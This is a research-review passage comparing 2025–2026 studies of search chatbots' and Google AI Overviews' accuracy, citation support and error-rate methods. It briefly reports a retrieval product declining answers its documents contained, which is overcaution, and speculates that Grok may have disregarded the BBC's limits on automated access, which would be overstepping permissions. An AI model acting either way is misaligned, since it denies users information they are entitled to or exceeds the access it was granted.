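Research on news readers gives this some support. According to CJR (2026), Nick Hagar of Northwestern University told a Tow Center panel that people know chatbots' answers are imperfect but find them too convenient to give up. But people who put up with errors might also put up with refusals, and nobody in these sources tested that. A search chatbot can also decline more helpfully than a model working from memory, because it can still show the pages it found.

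### Scoring systems that retrieve documents

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three commercial products that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer from a collection of uploaded documents. They loaded the same 1,000 web documents into each and asked 1,000 factual questions three times over. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost four, so answering was worthwhile only above 80% confidence. The collection did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions, and the researchers counted any answer to these as wrong, even a true one.

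| Product | Right | Declined | Answered without a supporting document | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 53 of 54 times | 0.793 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 12 of 54 times | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 9 of 54 times | 0.767 |

Gemini led on accuracy and OpenAI on the penalised score, although OpenAI's lead narrowly missed statistical significance. Much of that lead comes from the rule that when the document is missing, an answer from trained memory counts as wrong even if it is true. Gemini answered 53 questions with missing documents, and 33 of those answers were true. If true answers from memory counted as right, Gemini would score about 0.85 and OpenAI about 0.87. The stricter rule makes sense for a company that needs answers from its own files, because a model's memory will be far less reliable there than on public facts.

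All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product came last on both accuracy and the penalised score. The researchers had told Gemini and OpenAI's product to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but their own product never received that instruction. In pilot runs, a third of its failures were cases where it was too cautious and declined even though the retrieved text contained the answer.

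## Two measurements of Google's AI Overviews in 2026

According to Google, more than two billion people a month were seeing AI Overviews by July 2025. Two groups tested the overviews in early 2026. Oumi, an AI start-up, found that 9% of the overviews it graded lacked the right answer to a factual question. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in overviews. The two figures measure different kinds of error, so an overview can pass either test and fail the other.

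### Oumi's analysis for The New York Times

The New York Times commissioned the analysis and published the results in April 2026. The Star in Malaysia also ran the article, as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). It begins with Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the overview, there were no credible reports of his death. A Daily Mail article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death" appeared beneath it.

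Oumi asked Google 4,326 questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Between the rounds, Google replaced Gemini 2, which handled the most complex questions, with Gemini 3. Software ran each search in a browser, expanded the overview and took a screenshot, which another program converted to text. If no overview appeared, the software waited a minute and tried again. The overviews' accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

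The questions came from SimpleQA, which OpenAI built to test what models learned in training. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human annotators wrote them. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time, such as the name of the woman the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. The annotator then read answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could use the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second annotator answered the question independently, and OpenAI dropped it if the two disagreed.

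This made the questions hard for 2024 models. Without search, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of them correctly. They should be much easier for a system that searches, because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of them. The newspaper also reports Google's finding that Gemini 3 on its own gives incorrect information 28% of the time. Google says AI Overviews do better because they draw on search results, and Oumi's figures are consistent with that.

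GPT-5 compared each overview with the reference answer, though Oumi's account names GPT-4 in one place. The model checked only the answer to the question, so an overview could give the right date, add a false sentence and still count as correct. Neither Oumi nor the newspaper separates wrong answers from overviews that gave no answer, so the 9% may include both.

### Right answers without full support

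A second model, Oumi's own HallOumi++, checked whether the cited sources supported every claim in an overview. Between October and February the overviews became more accurate but harder to check, because the share of correct overviews containing something the sources did not support rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54%, calculated from the newspaper's percentages, to 39%.

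The 56% is easy to misread because one embellished sentence was enough to fail an overview, even if its links confirmed the answer the user wanted. The newspaper quotes Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, asking how anyone can check an answer that is true but unsupported. In many of these cases, a reader may have been able to check the answer itself, but not everything else in the overview.

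Oumi also set a strict standard for support. Many of Google's links lead to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi gave HallOumi++ only those passages, with the page's title and URL. It excluded any overview if it could not find all the passages. A claim counted as unsupported if the evidence for it was elsewhere on the page. By this standard, the sources supported 67% of claims. Oumi calls the rest hallucinated, which is a broader use of the word than in this report.

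Oumi doesn't know why support fell under Gemini 3. It suggests that reasoning models may invent more, which would fit Vectara's results. Another possible explanation is that the overviews became longer.

Two of the wrong answers in the article had different causes. When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The overview cited a Facebook post that gave no date, an inexact travel blog, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction.

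### Google's objections

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes". Ortiz (2026), in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, quotes a fuller statement in which Google objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, that SimpleQA is "known for being full of errors", and that its questions don't reflect what people search for.

The complaint about AI grading does little to undermine the accuracy figure, because it is simple to decide whether a text names Comrie's wife correctly. Wei and colleagues read 300 answers that a ChatGPT model had graded and disagreed with two of the grades. Google's researchers also use an AI grader for their own corrected version of SimpleQA, described in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). However, they found that the original grader could be inconsistent when a correct answer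 came with extra information, as it usually does in an overview.

Google has a better case on support, which is harder to judge. Oumi's staff checked HallOumi++ by hand on 25 accurate overviews and reported no false positives and about 3% false negatives. That is a small sample for a figure as prominent as 56%, particularly since two automatic graders' results for the claims of Reddit's chatbot had differed by more than a factor of two.

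SimpleQA contains errors. OpenAI had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions and concluded that about 3% were faulty. One asked which year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at a Canadian exhibition, which displayed it in both 2014 and 2015. Haas and colleagues cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions, mostly for reasons unrelated to accuracy. For example, 119 of the originals asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. But when they checked the remaining 1,218 questions for conflicting sources, they removed 145 (12%). The share of faulty questions in the full benchmark is probably lower, because they had favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a wrong reference answer makes a question look hard.

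They also tracked Gemini 2.5 Pro's score without search as they made these changes. The score is an F1, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| After removing repetition and restricted websites, and balancing topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
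| After resolving conflicts between sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| After accepting a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| After removing the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Oumi defends its choice of benchmark by pointing out that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other. This is a weak defence because, as the table shows, fixing the faults raised the score by 4.4 points, and Google's researchers then hid most of that gain by removing easy questions to keep the test difficult.

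If AI Overviews gained as much from the corrections, their error rate would be nearer 5% than 9%. They might gain less, because a system that reads Wikipedia can repeat an error in a reference answer taken from Wikipedia and be marked correct. Faulty questions are unlikely to explain the improvement between October and February, since Oumi used the same benchmark both times.

Google's strongest objection is that the questions are unrepresentative. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this was "somewhat valid". Few people need to know how many games Matija Radović played for a university basketball team in 2017–18. It is less clear whether this makes the measured error rate too high or too low. Obscure facts appear on few pages, which makes errors more likely, but every SimpleQA question has a settled answer, unlike many questions about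 health or breaking news. SimpleQA could not have included a question about Hogan's death, because annotators had to write questions that were answerable by the end of 2023.

Google could settle the matter with its own search records. But it has not published comprehensive accuracy data for AI Overviews that outsiders could verify, as the data scientist David Bader pointed out to Ortiz.

### Checking 98,020 claims

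For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used software to collect trending US searches from Google Trends every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026 and run them in a fresh browser. About half of the 55,393 searches were about sport. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of all the searches (13.7%). It did so for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest.

That result undermines the most repeated figure from The New York Times, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour. If every search produced an overview and 9% of overviews were wrong, Google would give about 51 million wrong answers an hour. If only 13.7% of searches produce one, the figure is about 7 million. Even this assumes that overviews are wrong as often for ordinary searches as for SimpleQA questions.

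Xu and colleagues used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the overviews into atomic claims. The model replaced pronouns with names so that each claim could stand alone, and left out opinions and advice. The paper includes an overview about the 2026 draft of the NFL, the American football league, with the 13 claims the model extracted. One is that the first round starts on Thursday 23 April at 8 pm. The list has ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes as broadcasters but omits ESPN, which the overview also named.

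Such gaps were common. Two annotators checked 1,379 claims from 100 overviews and found only 24 faulty ones, but 273 facts were missing, so the model had captured about 83% of the facts it should have. The missing facts would distort the final rate only if the cited pages supported them more or less often than the facts it captured, which the annotators did not check.

The same model then compared each claim with the text of all the pages the overview cited, and gave it one of five labels.

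| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The cited pages state the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it, but in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages contradict one another about it | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues call unsupported. "Omitted" means that the claim is missing from the cited pages, whereas Willison and the EBU's journalists described facts missing from the answer. For example, one overview stated that AXS, a ticket seller, had tickets for the Coachella music festival. The claim may well be true, but none of the overview's sources mentioned AXS. "Incorrect" likewise means incorrect according to the cited pages, although the paper's example is also factually wrong. That overview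 described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while its sources explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

To test the model's labels, two annotators reviewed 100 of them, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. They agreed with all 60 of the unsupported labels, but found that two of the 40 claims labelled as supported should have been flagged. This is good evidence that the flagged claims lacked support, but 40 labels are too few to estimate precisely how many unsupported claims the model missed. If one in 20 of all the supported labels were wrong, as in this sample, the true rate of unsupported claims would be about 15%.

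Other problems raise the unsupported rate instead. The software did not collect pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which made up about 14% of the references. Xu and colleagues calculate that if those pages supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported rate would fall to 5.3%. By their own definitions, that is too low, because a claim that one page supports and another contradicts is ambiguous and still counts as unsupported. If the missing pages supported only the omitted claims, the rate would be about 6.7%.

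Some pages also changed before the software read them. In the climate category, which consisted largely of weather searches, the cited pages supported only 48% of claims. Google had apparently reported the temperature correctly, but the page showed a new one by the time the software opened it, often hours or days later.

### Credible sources and supported claims

Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in an AI Overview did not appear on the first page of results for the same query, although Google had said that top search results back up what the overviews show. Websites cited in overviews scored better than first-page results on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several ratings of news sites, averaging 0.732 compared with 0.611. A different measure, based on links between news sites, showed no significant difference.

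Xu and colleagues describe source quality and claim support as largely independent. Overviews about sport cited slightly more credible websites than those about health or politics, but the share of sport claims supported by the cited pages was close to average, while the pages supported 94.8% of health claims and 93.7% of political ones. A model can add its own details even when it summarises a reputable page, so Google can't fix this problem just by choosing better websites.

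Xu and colleagues' figure of 94.8% for health conflicts with Agnoli and colleagues' estimate of 56.7%. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches, and they accepted support from any page the overview cited. This may explain some of the gap, but the gap is too large to dismiss, and 94.8% should not be quoted as the reliability of Google's health answers.

### Why 9% wrong and 11% unsupported are different quantities

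Oumi's 9% is a percentage of answers, each of which GPT-5 compared with a known correct answer. The 11% is a percentage of individual claims, which Grok compared with the sources the overview cited. Each overview contained about 13 claims. The same overview can therefore score very differently on the two measurements.

| Overview | Oumi's accuracy grade | Likely label from Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
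| The Marley museum opened in 1987 (Wikipedia gives both years) | Wrong | Ambiguous |
| There is no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction (the cited site lists him) | Wrong | Incorrect |
| A right answer, plus a true detail that no cited page mentions | Right | Clear for the answer, omitted for the detail |
| A false date that every cited page repeats | Wrong | Clear |

Subtracting one percentage from the other, or averaging them, would give a meaningless number. Oumi found that wrong answers became less common between October and February while unsupported claims became more common, so the two quantities can move in opposite directions.

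The two studies are most directly comparable on the share of claims that the sources supported, which was 67% for Oumi and 89% for Xu and colleagues. Oumi's grader saw only the linked passages, whereas Grok received all the text the software could extract from each page, and this difference alone would make Oumi's figure lower. The questions also differed. A trending search usually concerns something that many news sites have just covered, while a SimpleQA question may depend on a single line in an encyclopedia.

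About 44% of the correct overviews in Oumi's February round were fully supported, and 41.9% of all overviews were in the other study. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the two groups defined support very differently.

### Later tests and AI Mode

Both studies describe Gemini 3, and Google launched its successor, Gemini 3.5, in May 2026. Neither covered AI Mode.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, included AI Mode in a report that July. Its researchers ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts and analysed over 2,100 responses from AI Mode and AI Overviews, according to *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026). They found inaccurate information, instructions for making deepfakes and poor handling of mental health crises, and rated both features an "unacceptable risk" for children.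 The rating is a judgement about harm, and accuracy is only one part of it, so it can't be compared with the 9% or the 11%.

In August, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested chatbots and search engines with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than ordinary search engines did. AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. A company's chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to how its search summaries perform, even when both use similar models.

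Google responded to Common Sense Media much as it had to Oumi. In *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe* (McNeal, 2026), a spokesperson calls the queries "ambiguous and contrived" and unlike the way people use Search. Outsiders can't fully answer this objection. Trending searches are the best substitute so far, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they under-represent rare and less urgent queries, where jokes and planted pages have done the most damage. Collecting even the trending searches took considerable effort because Google's defences against automated traffic kept interrupting the software. Xu and colleagues ask Google to publish performance targets for each topic and to give independent researchers a way to audit the overviews directly.

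## Six chatbots questioned about the day's news

Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews with questions whose answers a model could have learned in training, so a right answer did not prove that the search had worked. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, researchers, most of them at Stanford University, instead asked about news that was only hours old. They put 2,100 questions to each of six chatbots between 9 and 22 February 2026. The best chatbots got about 95% right. Scores were lower when the chatbots had to write the answer themselves or when the question was in Hindi, and fell furthest when the question contained a mistake.

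### Facts too new for trained memory

Each day the researchers collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services, which publish in English (for the United States and Canada), French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the six models tested, wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service. All six then answered the same questions, using their companies' own web search.

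None of the models had training data from after January 2025, so they could not have memorised a report from February 2026. A right answer had to come from the search or a good guess. To measure how well the models could guess, the researchers turned off search for the English questions. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%, still above the 20% expected from random guessing among five options.

The gain from search, 31 to 46 percentage points in the BBC test, is a better measure of what retrieval contributed than the final score, because models can answer some questions correctly without search. News stories often continue older ones, which helps a model guess. Some questions were about old facts mentioned in a new article, such as the size of a land grant in Florida in 1813. The answer options may also give clues. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026)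 asked five older models about news published after their training, with four possible answers and the option of declining. Without search, the models declined 43% to 77% of the questions, but 69% to 79% of the answers they gave were right.

### What the answer options hide

*Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, summarises the study's results and breaks them down by language.

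| Model | All six services | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage because it wrote the questions, and its lead over Grok 4 is small enough for that to matter. The scores reflect only the option each model chose, whereas the EBU's journalists graded the whole answer.

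One multiple-choice question asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia in 2023, and the correct option was about 6,240 per 100,000 people. GPT-5 did not find that figure, so it divided the number of licences in 2023 by the province's 2019 population. It got about 6,050 per 100,000 and chose the nearest option, which earned full marks. If the question had been free-form, GPT-5 would probably have answered 6,050, and a grader would have had to decide whether that was close enough.

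The researchers tested this difference on one day, 6 April 2026, by asking the same questions with and without answer options. Three language models graded the free answers and counted any failure to answer as wrong. The ranges below show how much their grades differed.

| Model | Multiple choice | Free answer | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | 82–86% | 11–15 |
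| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 75.3–76.7% | 17–18 |
| Grok 4 | 92.7% | 78.7–79.3% | 13–14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 78.0–78.7% | 14–15 |
| GPT-5 | 81.3% | 64.7–66.0% | 15–17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.3% | 45.3–47.3% | 22–24 |

The paper's abstract states that the best systems lose "11–13%" when answering in free form, but these figures are percentage points. GPT-4o mini's reported loss of 22%, for example, amounts to nearly a third of its right answers. The 11 and 13 apply only to Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, as scored by the most lenient grader. Gemini 3 Pro's result covers just 100 questions, none of them in Hindi or French, because data for those languages was incomplete.

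According to the paper, the models ranked the same on multiple-choice and free-form questions, but Claude fell from second place to fourth on the free-form ones. That change means little, because Claude led the next two models by only one question out of 150 on multiple choice. The overall drop in accuracy is much clearer. Even the leading models failed to correctly answer between a seventh and a quarter of the free-form questions, compared with fewer than one in ten on multiple choice.

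### Pages missed and pages misread

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers from February by cause.

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found no page with enough relevant content | 38.8% |
| The model used a page on the right topic with different details | 32.7% |
| The model had the right information but gave its answer in the wrong form | 9.2% |
| The model's own reasoning or beliefs overrode the page | 8.2% |
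| The model attached a fact to the wrong person or thing | 4.5% |
| The model misread the right page | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| The model dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

Suzgun and colleagues add the first two rows together and attribute more than 70% of the errors to retrieval. They conclude that a model that finds the right page almost always extracts the right answer. The count of only 49 misreadings in 12,600 answers supports this.

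The second row, however, covers more than one kind of failure. One question was how many people the authorities had evacuated from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir during floods. BBC Arabic reported about 180,000. GPT-5 found the wrong pages. It cited two articles that gave 50,000, which was not among the options, and chose 10,000.

When asked about the budget of the television series *Heated Rivalry*, Claude answered 3.6 million Canadian dollars. Two of the sources it found put the budget at less than 5 million Canadian dollars an episode, which matched the BBC, and a third gave $3.6 million, apparently the same sum in US dollars. The paper presents this too as a failure of retrieval and grounding, but the right figure was in Claude's search results. All three graders agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors, so the share attributed to each cause is approximate.

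Some answers may have been marked wrong because of the BBC article. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that 135 million people had watched Bad Bunny's half-time show at the Super Bowl, while the BBC gave 125 million. Gemini also cited the ratings company Nielsen's figures of 128.2 million for the show and 124.9 million for the game. If Nielsen's figures are right, the BBC's number was for the game, and neither option was correct.

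In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about retrieval. They asked newer models 144 difficult questions about changing facts, and GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1% correctly. When a model failed, they checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence. They then gave the model only the correct evidence and, if it succeeded, added the other search results back in.

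Of GPT-5.4's 18 failures, 88.9% involved a mistake after retrieval and 27.8% involved the search. Of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 26 failures, 100% involved a mistake after retrieval and 23.1% involved the search. A failure could count in both groups. The significance tests are also based on these small numbers of failures. In the most common type of failure, the model could answer from the correct evidence alone but went wrong when conflicting pages were present.

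The two studies disagree partly because they classify errors differently. If a model has both a right page and a wrong one and uses the wrong one, Hu and colleagues count a mistake after retrieval, while the BBC study may put the same error in its second row. The questions also differ. Many of the BBC questions depend on a single detail in one article, which is hard to find but easy to read. Many questions in the other test require several steps, and their writers revised some of them until leading models failed them. The 70% should therefore not be used as a general estimate of how many errors better search would fix.

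### Hindi and the sources behind the answers

The models' average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% in five of the languages but 79.3% in Hindi, every model's worst language. Excluding GPT-4o mini, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% in the other languages, according to *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

The researchers argue that the models understood Hindi but often answered from English pages. For example, BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, while English-language sources give 10% to 12%, and GPT-5 answered 10%. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more than any other website, including every Hindi news outlet, but it accounted for only 3.1% of the citations, so it can't explain the whole gap.

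The test without search is stronger evidence. Without search, accuracy was close to 60% in Hindi, about the same as in English, but turning search on helped less in Hindi than in any other language. GPT-5 gained 15 points in Hindi, compared with 31 in English. If the models had struggled with Hindi itself, their accuracy without search should have been lower too.

Two features of the study probably made the gap larger. BBC Hindi published more local, transport and education stories, which were harder for the models in every language. The researchers also sent all the questions from servers in the United States, where a search may favour English pages.

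The BBC's restrictions on AI companies may also have affected the results. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 6.9% and Gemini 3 Pro in 4.1%. GPT-5 almost never cited it, and Claude and GPT-4o mini never did. Grok may have followed the BBC's limits on automated access less strictly, which would have given it an advantage on questions written from BBC articles. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, so most of the facts were available elsewhere. Facts reported by a small local newspaper would be less likely to be available elsewhere, so the test may overstate how well chatbots handle news that few outlets cover.

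Chatbots still use different sources. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced five models' sources on that year's US Senate races and found that Grok favoured the New York Times while Claude relied on Wikipedia.

### Questions with a mistake in them

People often misremember the news they ask about. To imitate this, the researchers changed one detail in each of 100 English questions over four days and added a sixth option, such as "None of the above", which was the right choice. They gave these questions to four of the models.

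One question was about the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr. and included the false claim that he had died at 84. It was his father, the civil rights leader, who had died. GPT-5 gave the son's birth name and did not mention that the son was alive.

| Model | Right on normal questions | Right on questions with a mistake | Pointed out the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
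| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 did barely better than random guessing, which would score 16.7%. But the scoring can penalise answers that would help a user. A model that explained the mix-up and then chose Jesse Louis Burns, the father's birth name, would have lost the point. This may be one reason Gemini and Claude pointed out most of the mistakes yet got only about half the questions right.

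Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok did best because its search often recovered the right facts even when it missed the mistake. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a test in which the right choice was to reject all the facts offered. Grok may instead have chosen the sixth option more readily. The last column is more useful to a user because it shows how often a model gave some warning.

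The alterations were small and designed to be plausible, so ordinary questions would probably mislead the models less often. The foreign propaganda in the test that Huo reported may have been easier for chatbots to reject because fact-checkers have often written about such stories, while nobody publishes corrections of an individual user's mistake.

A routine request can also contain a false assumption. In an example from *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), a model was asked to summarise a lecture by Elon Musk at Tsinghua University and did so, although the lecture never took place. Chatbots could check every request for such assumptions, but *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that unreliable checks make answers to ordinary questions worse.

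### Newer models and fresh facts

The BBC study covered two weeks in February, and its results don't show how models released since then perform. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested one of these newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, on facts that had changed after its training, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. Luna is the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. With live search, it got 93.5% of its free answers right, not counting questions it declined, compared with 23.3% without search.

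The 93.5% score is well above the free-form scores from April, but it doesn't prove progress, because the questions differed in difficulty. A footballer's current club is usually in the first line of his Wikipedia page, so it is easier to find than a detail from one news report.

In 53.6% of the cases where it searched, Luna opened none of the pages it found and relied only on the short extracts in the list of results. On 8 August 2026, the researchers asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own website.

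Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six versions of other models identical search results. Answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when a model opened no page, and 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. In a separate test on sport, Google's Gemma model accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims when it had to find the page itself, but none when the page was already in its prompt. Such errors happen when the search finds the right page but the model never opens it.

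Readers could have caught many of these errors by following the links. When the researchers asked for a source and a model gave an outdated answer, 27 of the 33 citations led to a page that contradicted the answer.

AI products still answered some practical questions about voting incorrectly in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR report, gives results for seven products, including Google's AI Overviews. About 13.9% of their answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three and ChatGPT about one time in ten, so the average is a poor guide to any single product.

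## Why measured error rates differ and how to measure one well

Published error rates for search chatbots range from below 1% to more than 60%, and a single test can produce much of that range. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of Forum AI's test of four chatbots. Between 0.85% and 4.3% of the chatbots' claims were false, but 9% to 43% of their answers contained at least one false claim.

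The table below compares ten studies and shows every result as a failure rate. In the 2023 Stanford audit, for example, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported, so the table lists 48.5%.

| Study and test date | Products | Questions | Unit | Grader | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diakopoulos, February 2023 | Bing | 15 on news | Answer | One researcher | Any factual inaccuracy | 47% |
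| Liu and colleagues, February–March 2023 | Four search chatbots | 1,450 mixed queries | Sentence | Paid annotators | Citations do not fully support it | 48.5% |
| AlgorithmWatch, August–October 2023 | Bing Chat | 867 on elections | Answer | 13 people | Any false statement | 31% |
| Tow Center, February 2025 | Eight AI search tools | 200 news excerpts to trace | Answer | Researchers | Wrong article, publisher or address | Over 60% |
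| EBU, May–June 2025 | Four free chatbots | 30 on news | Answer | 271 journalists | A significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Oumi, February 2026 | AI Overviews | SimpleQA | Answer | GPT-5 | Lacks the right answer | 9% |
| *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, February 2026 | Six chatbots | 2,100 on the day's news | Answer | Automatic match | Wrong option chosen | 4% to 31% |
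| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | AI Overviews | Trending searches | Claim | Grok 4.1 | Cited pages do not support it | 11% |
| Wilde and colleagues, May 2026 | Four chatbots | 3,135 on politics and news | Claim | AI judge | Evidence clearly contradicts it | 0.85% to 4.3% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | AI Overviews | 3,611 on health | Cited statement | Oumi's classifier, corrected | Its own citations do not support it | 43% |

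No two of these studies share the same products, questions, unit and standard. The fall from 47% in 2023 to 9% in 2026 therefore doesn't show that search chatbots became five times as accurate.

Comparisons are more informative when they change only one thing. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, six chatbots answered the same questions with and without answer options. Their combined accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 70% without them. Only the format changed, so the 16-point difference came from the format.

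### Answers, sentences and claims

If 89% of claims are supported and an answer has ten independent claims, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.89 to the tenth power, or about 31%. It would therefore be accurate to report either that 89% of the system's claims are supported or that about 69% of its answers contain at least one unsupported claim.

In practice, errors aren't independent. The overviews that Xu and colleagues studied had 12.9 claims on average, so independent errors would leave about 22% of overviews fully supported. The actual share was 41.9%. Some of the gap arises because overviews differ in length, and short ones are more likely to be fully supported. But errors also cluster within particular overviews. In 205 of the 7,491 overviews, the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims, and in 64 they supported none. If errors were independent, only about one 13-claim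 overview in 5,500 would have most of its claims unsupported.

One would expect errors to cluster, because the claims in an answer often come from the same few pages. If a system is asked about the singer Mike Patton and retrieves a page about another man with that name, every claim it takes from that page is wrong about the singer.

Wilde and colleagues' results show the same pattern. The last column shows what their claim rates would imply if errors were independent and all answers had the average length.

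| Chatbot | False claims | Claims per answer | Answers with a false claim | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.85% | 13.9 | 8.9% | 11% |
| Gemini | 3.07% | 11.5 | 24.6% | 30% |
| Grok | 3.62% | 19.0 | 42.9% | 50% |
| Claude | 4.30% | 17.0 | 41.1% | 53% |

Claude had the highest share of false claims, but Grok had the highest share of answers with at least one false claim, so which chatbot did worst depends on whether you count claims or answers. The share of false claims matters more to someone who needs one fact from an answer, and the share of answers with a false claim matters more to someone who will copy the whole text.

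Studies also differ in how much text they count as one claim. Oumi checked overviews sentence by sentence, so it counted 4,876 claims in 1,609 overviews, about three each. If a sentence contains three or four atomic claims, each with an independent 89% chance of being supported, the whole sentence is fully supported 63% to 70% of the time. Oumi's figure was 67%, so the difference in units could explain much of the gap between it and the other study's 89%, although Oumi's grader also saw less of each page.

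### Denominators and standards

A rate also depends on what the researchers leave out. Agnoli and colleagues split their health overviews into 24,060 statements but could score only 12,175 of them against a citation. Their classifier marked 5,735 of those, or 47.1%, as supported. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Counting these as failures, as citation recall does, would lower the supported share to 33%.

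Graders also find more errors when they are told specifically what to look for. In the same study, GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians. One general criterion required the text to contain no factually incorrect information, and 93.4% of the overviews graded on it passed. For 2,065 questions, physicians had also named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. On these questions, 22.2% of the overviews made such a claim, as did 28% of those that had passed the general check.

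Wilde and colleagues' fact-checkers marked a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it. A claim that no cited page mentioned could pass this test but would count as unsupported in a citation audit. This lenient standard is one reason their claim-level error rates are so much lower than 11%.

Question complexity can't explain most of the gap between the support Agnoli and colleagues measured and 89%. They suggest that their complex health questions help to explain the low support, but support fell only from 52.2% for the least complex questions to 46.3% for the most complex.

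### A procedure

A good measurement of a search chatbot's error rate would follow these steps:

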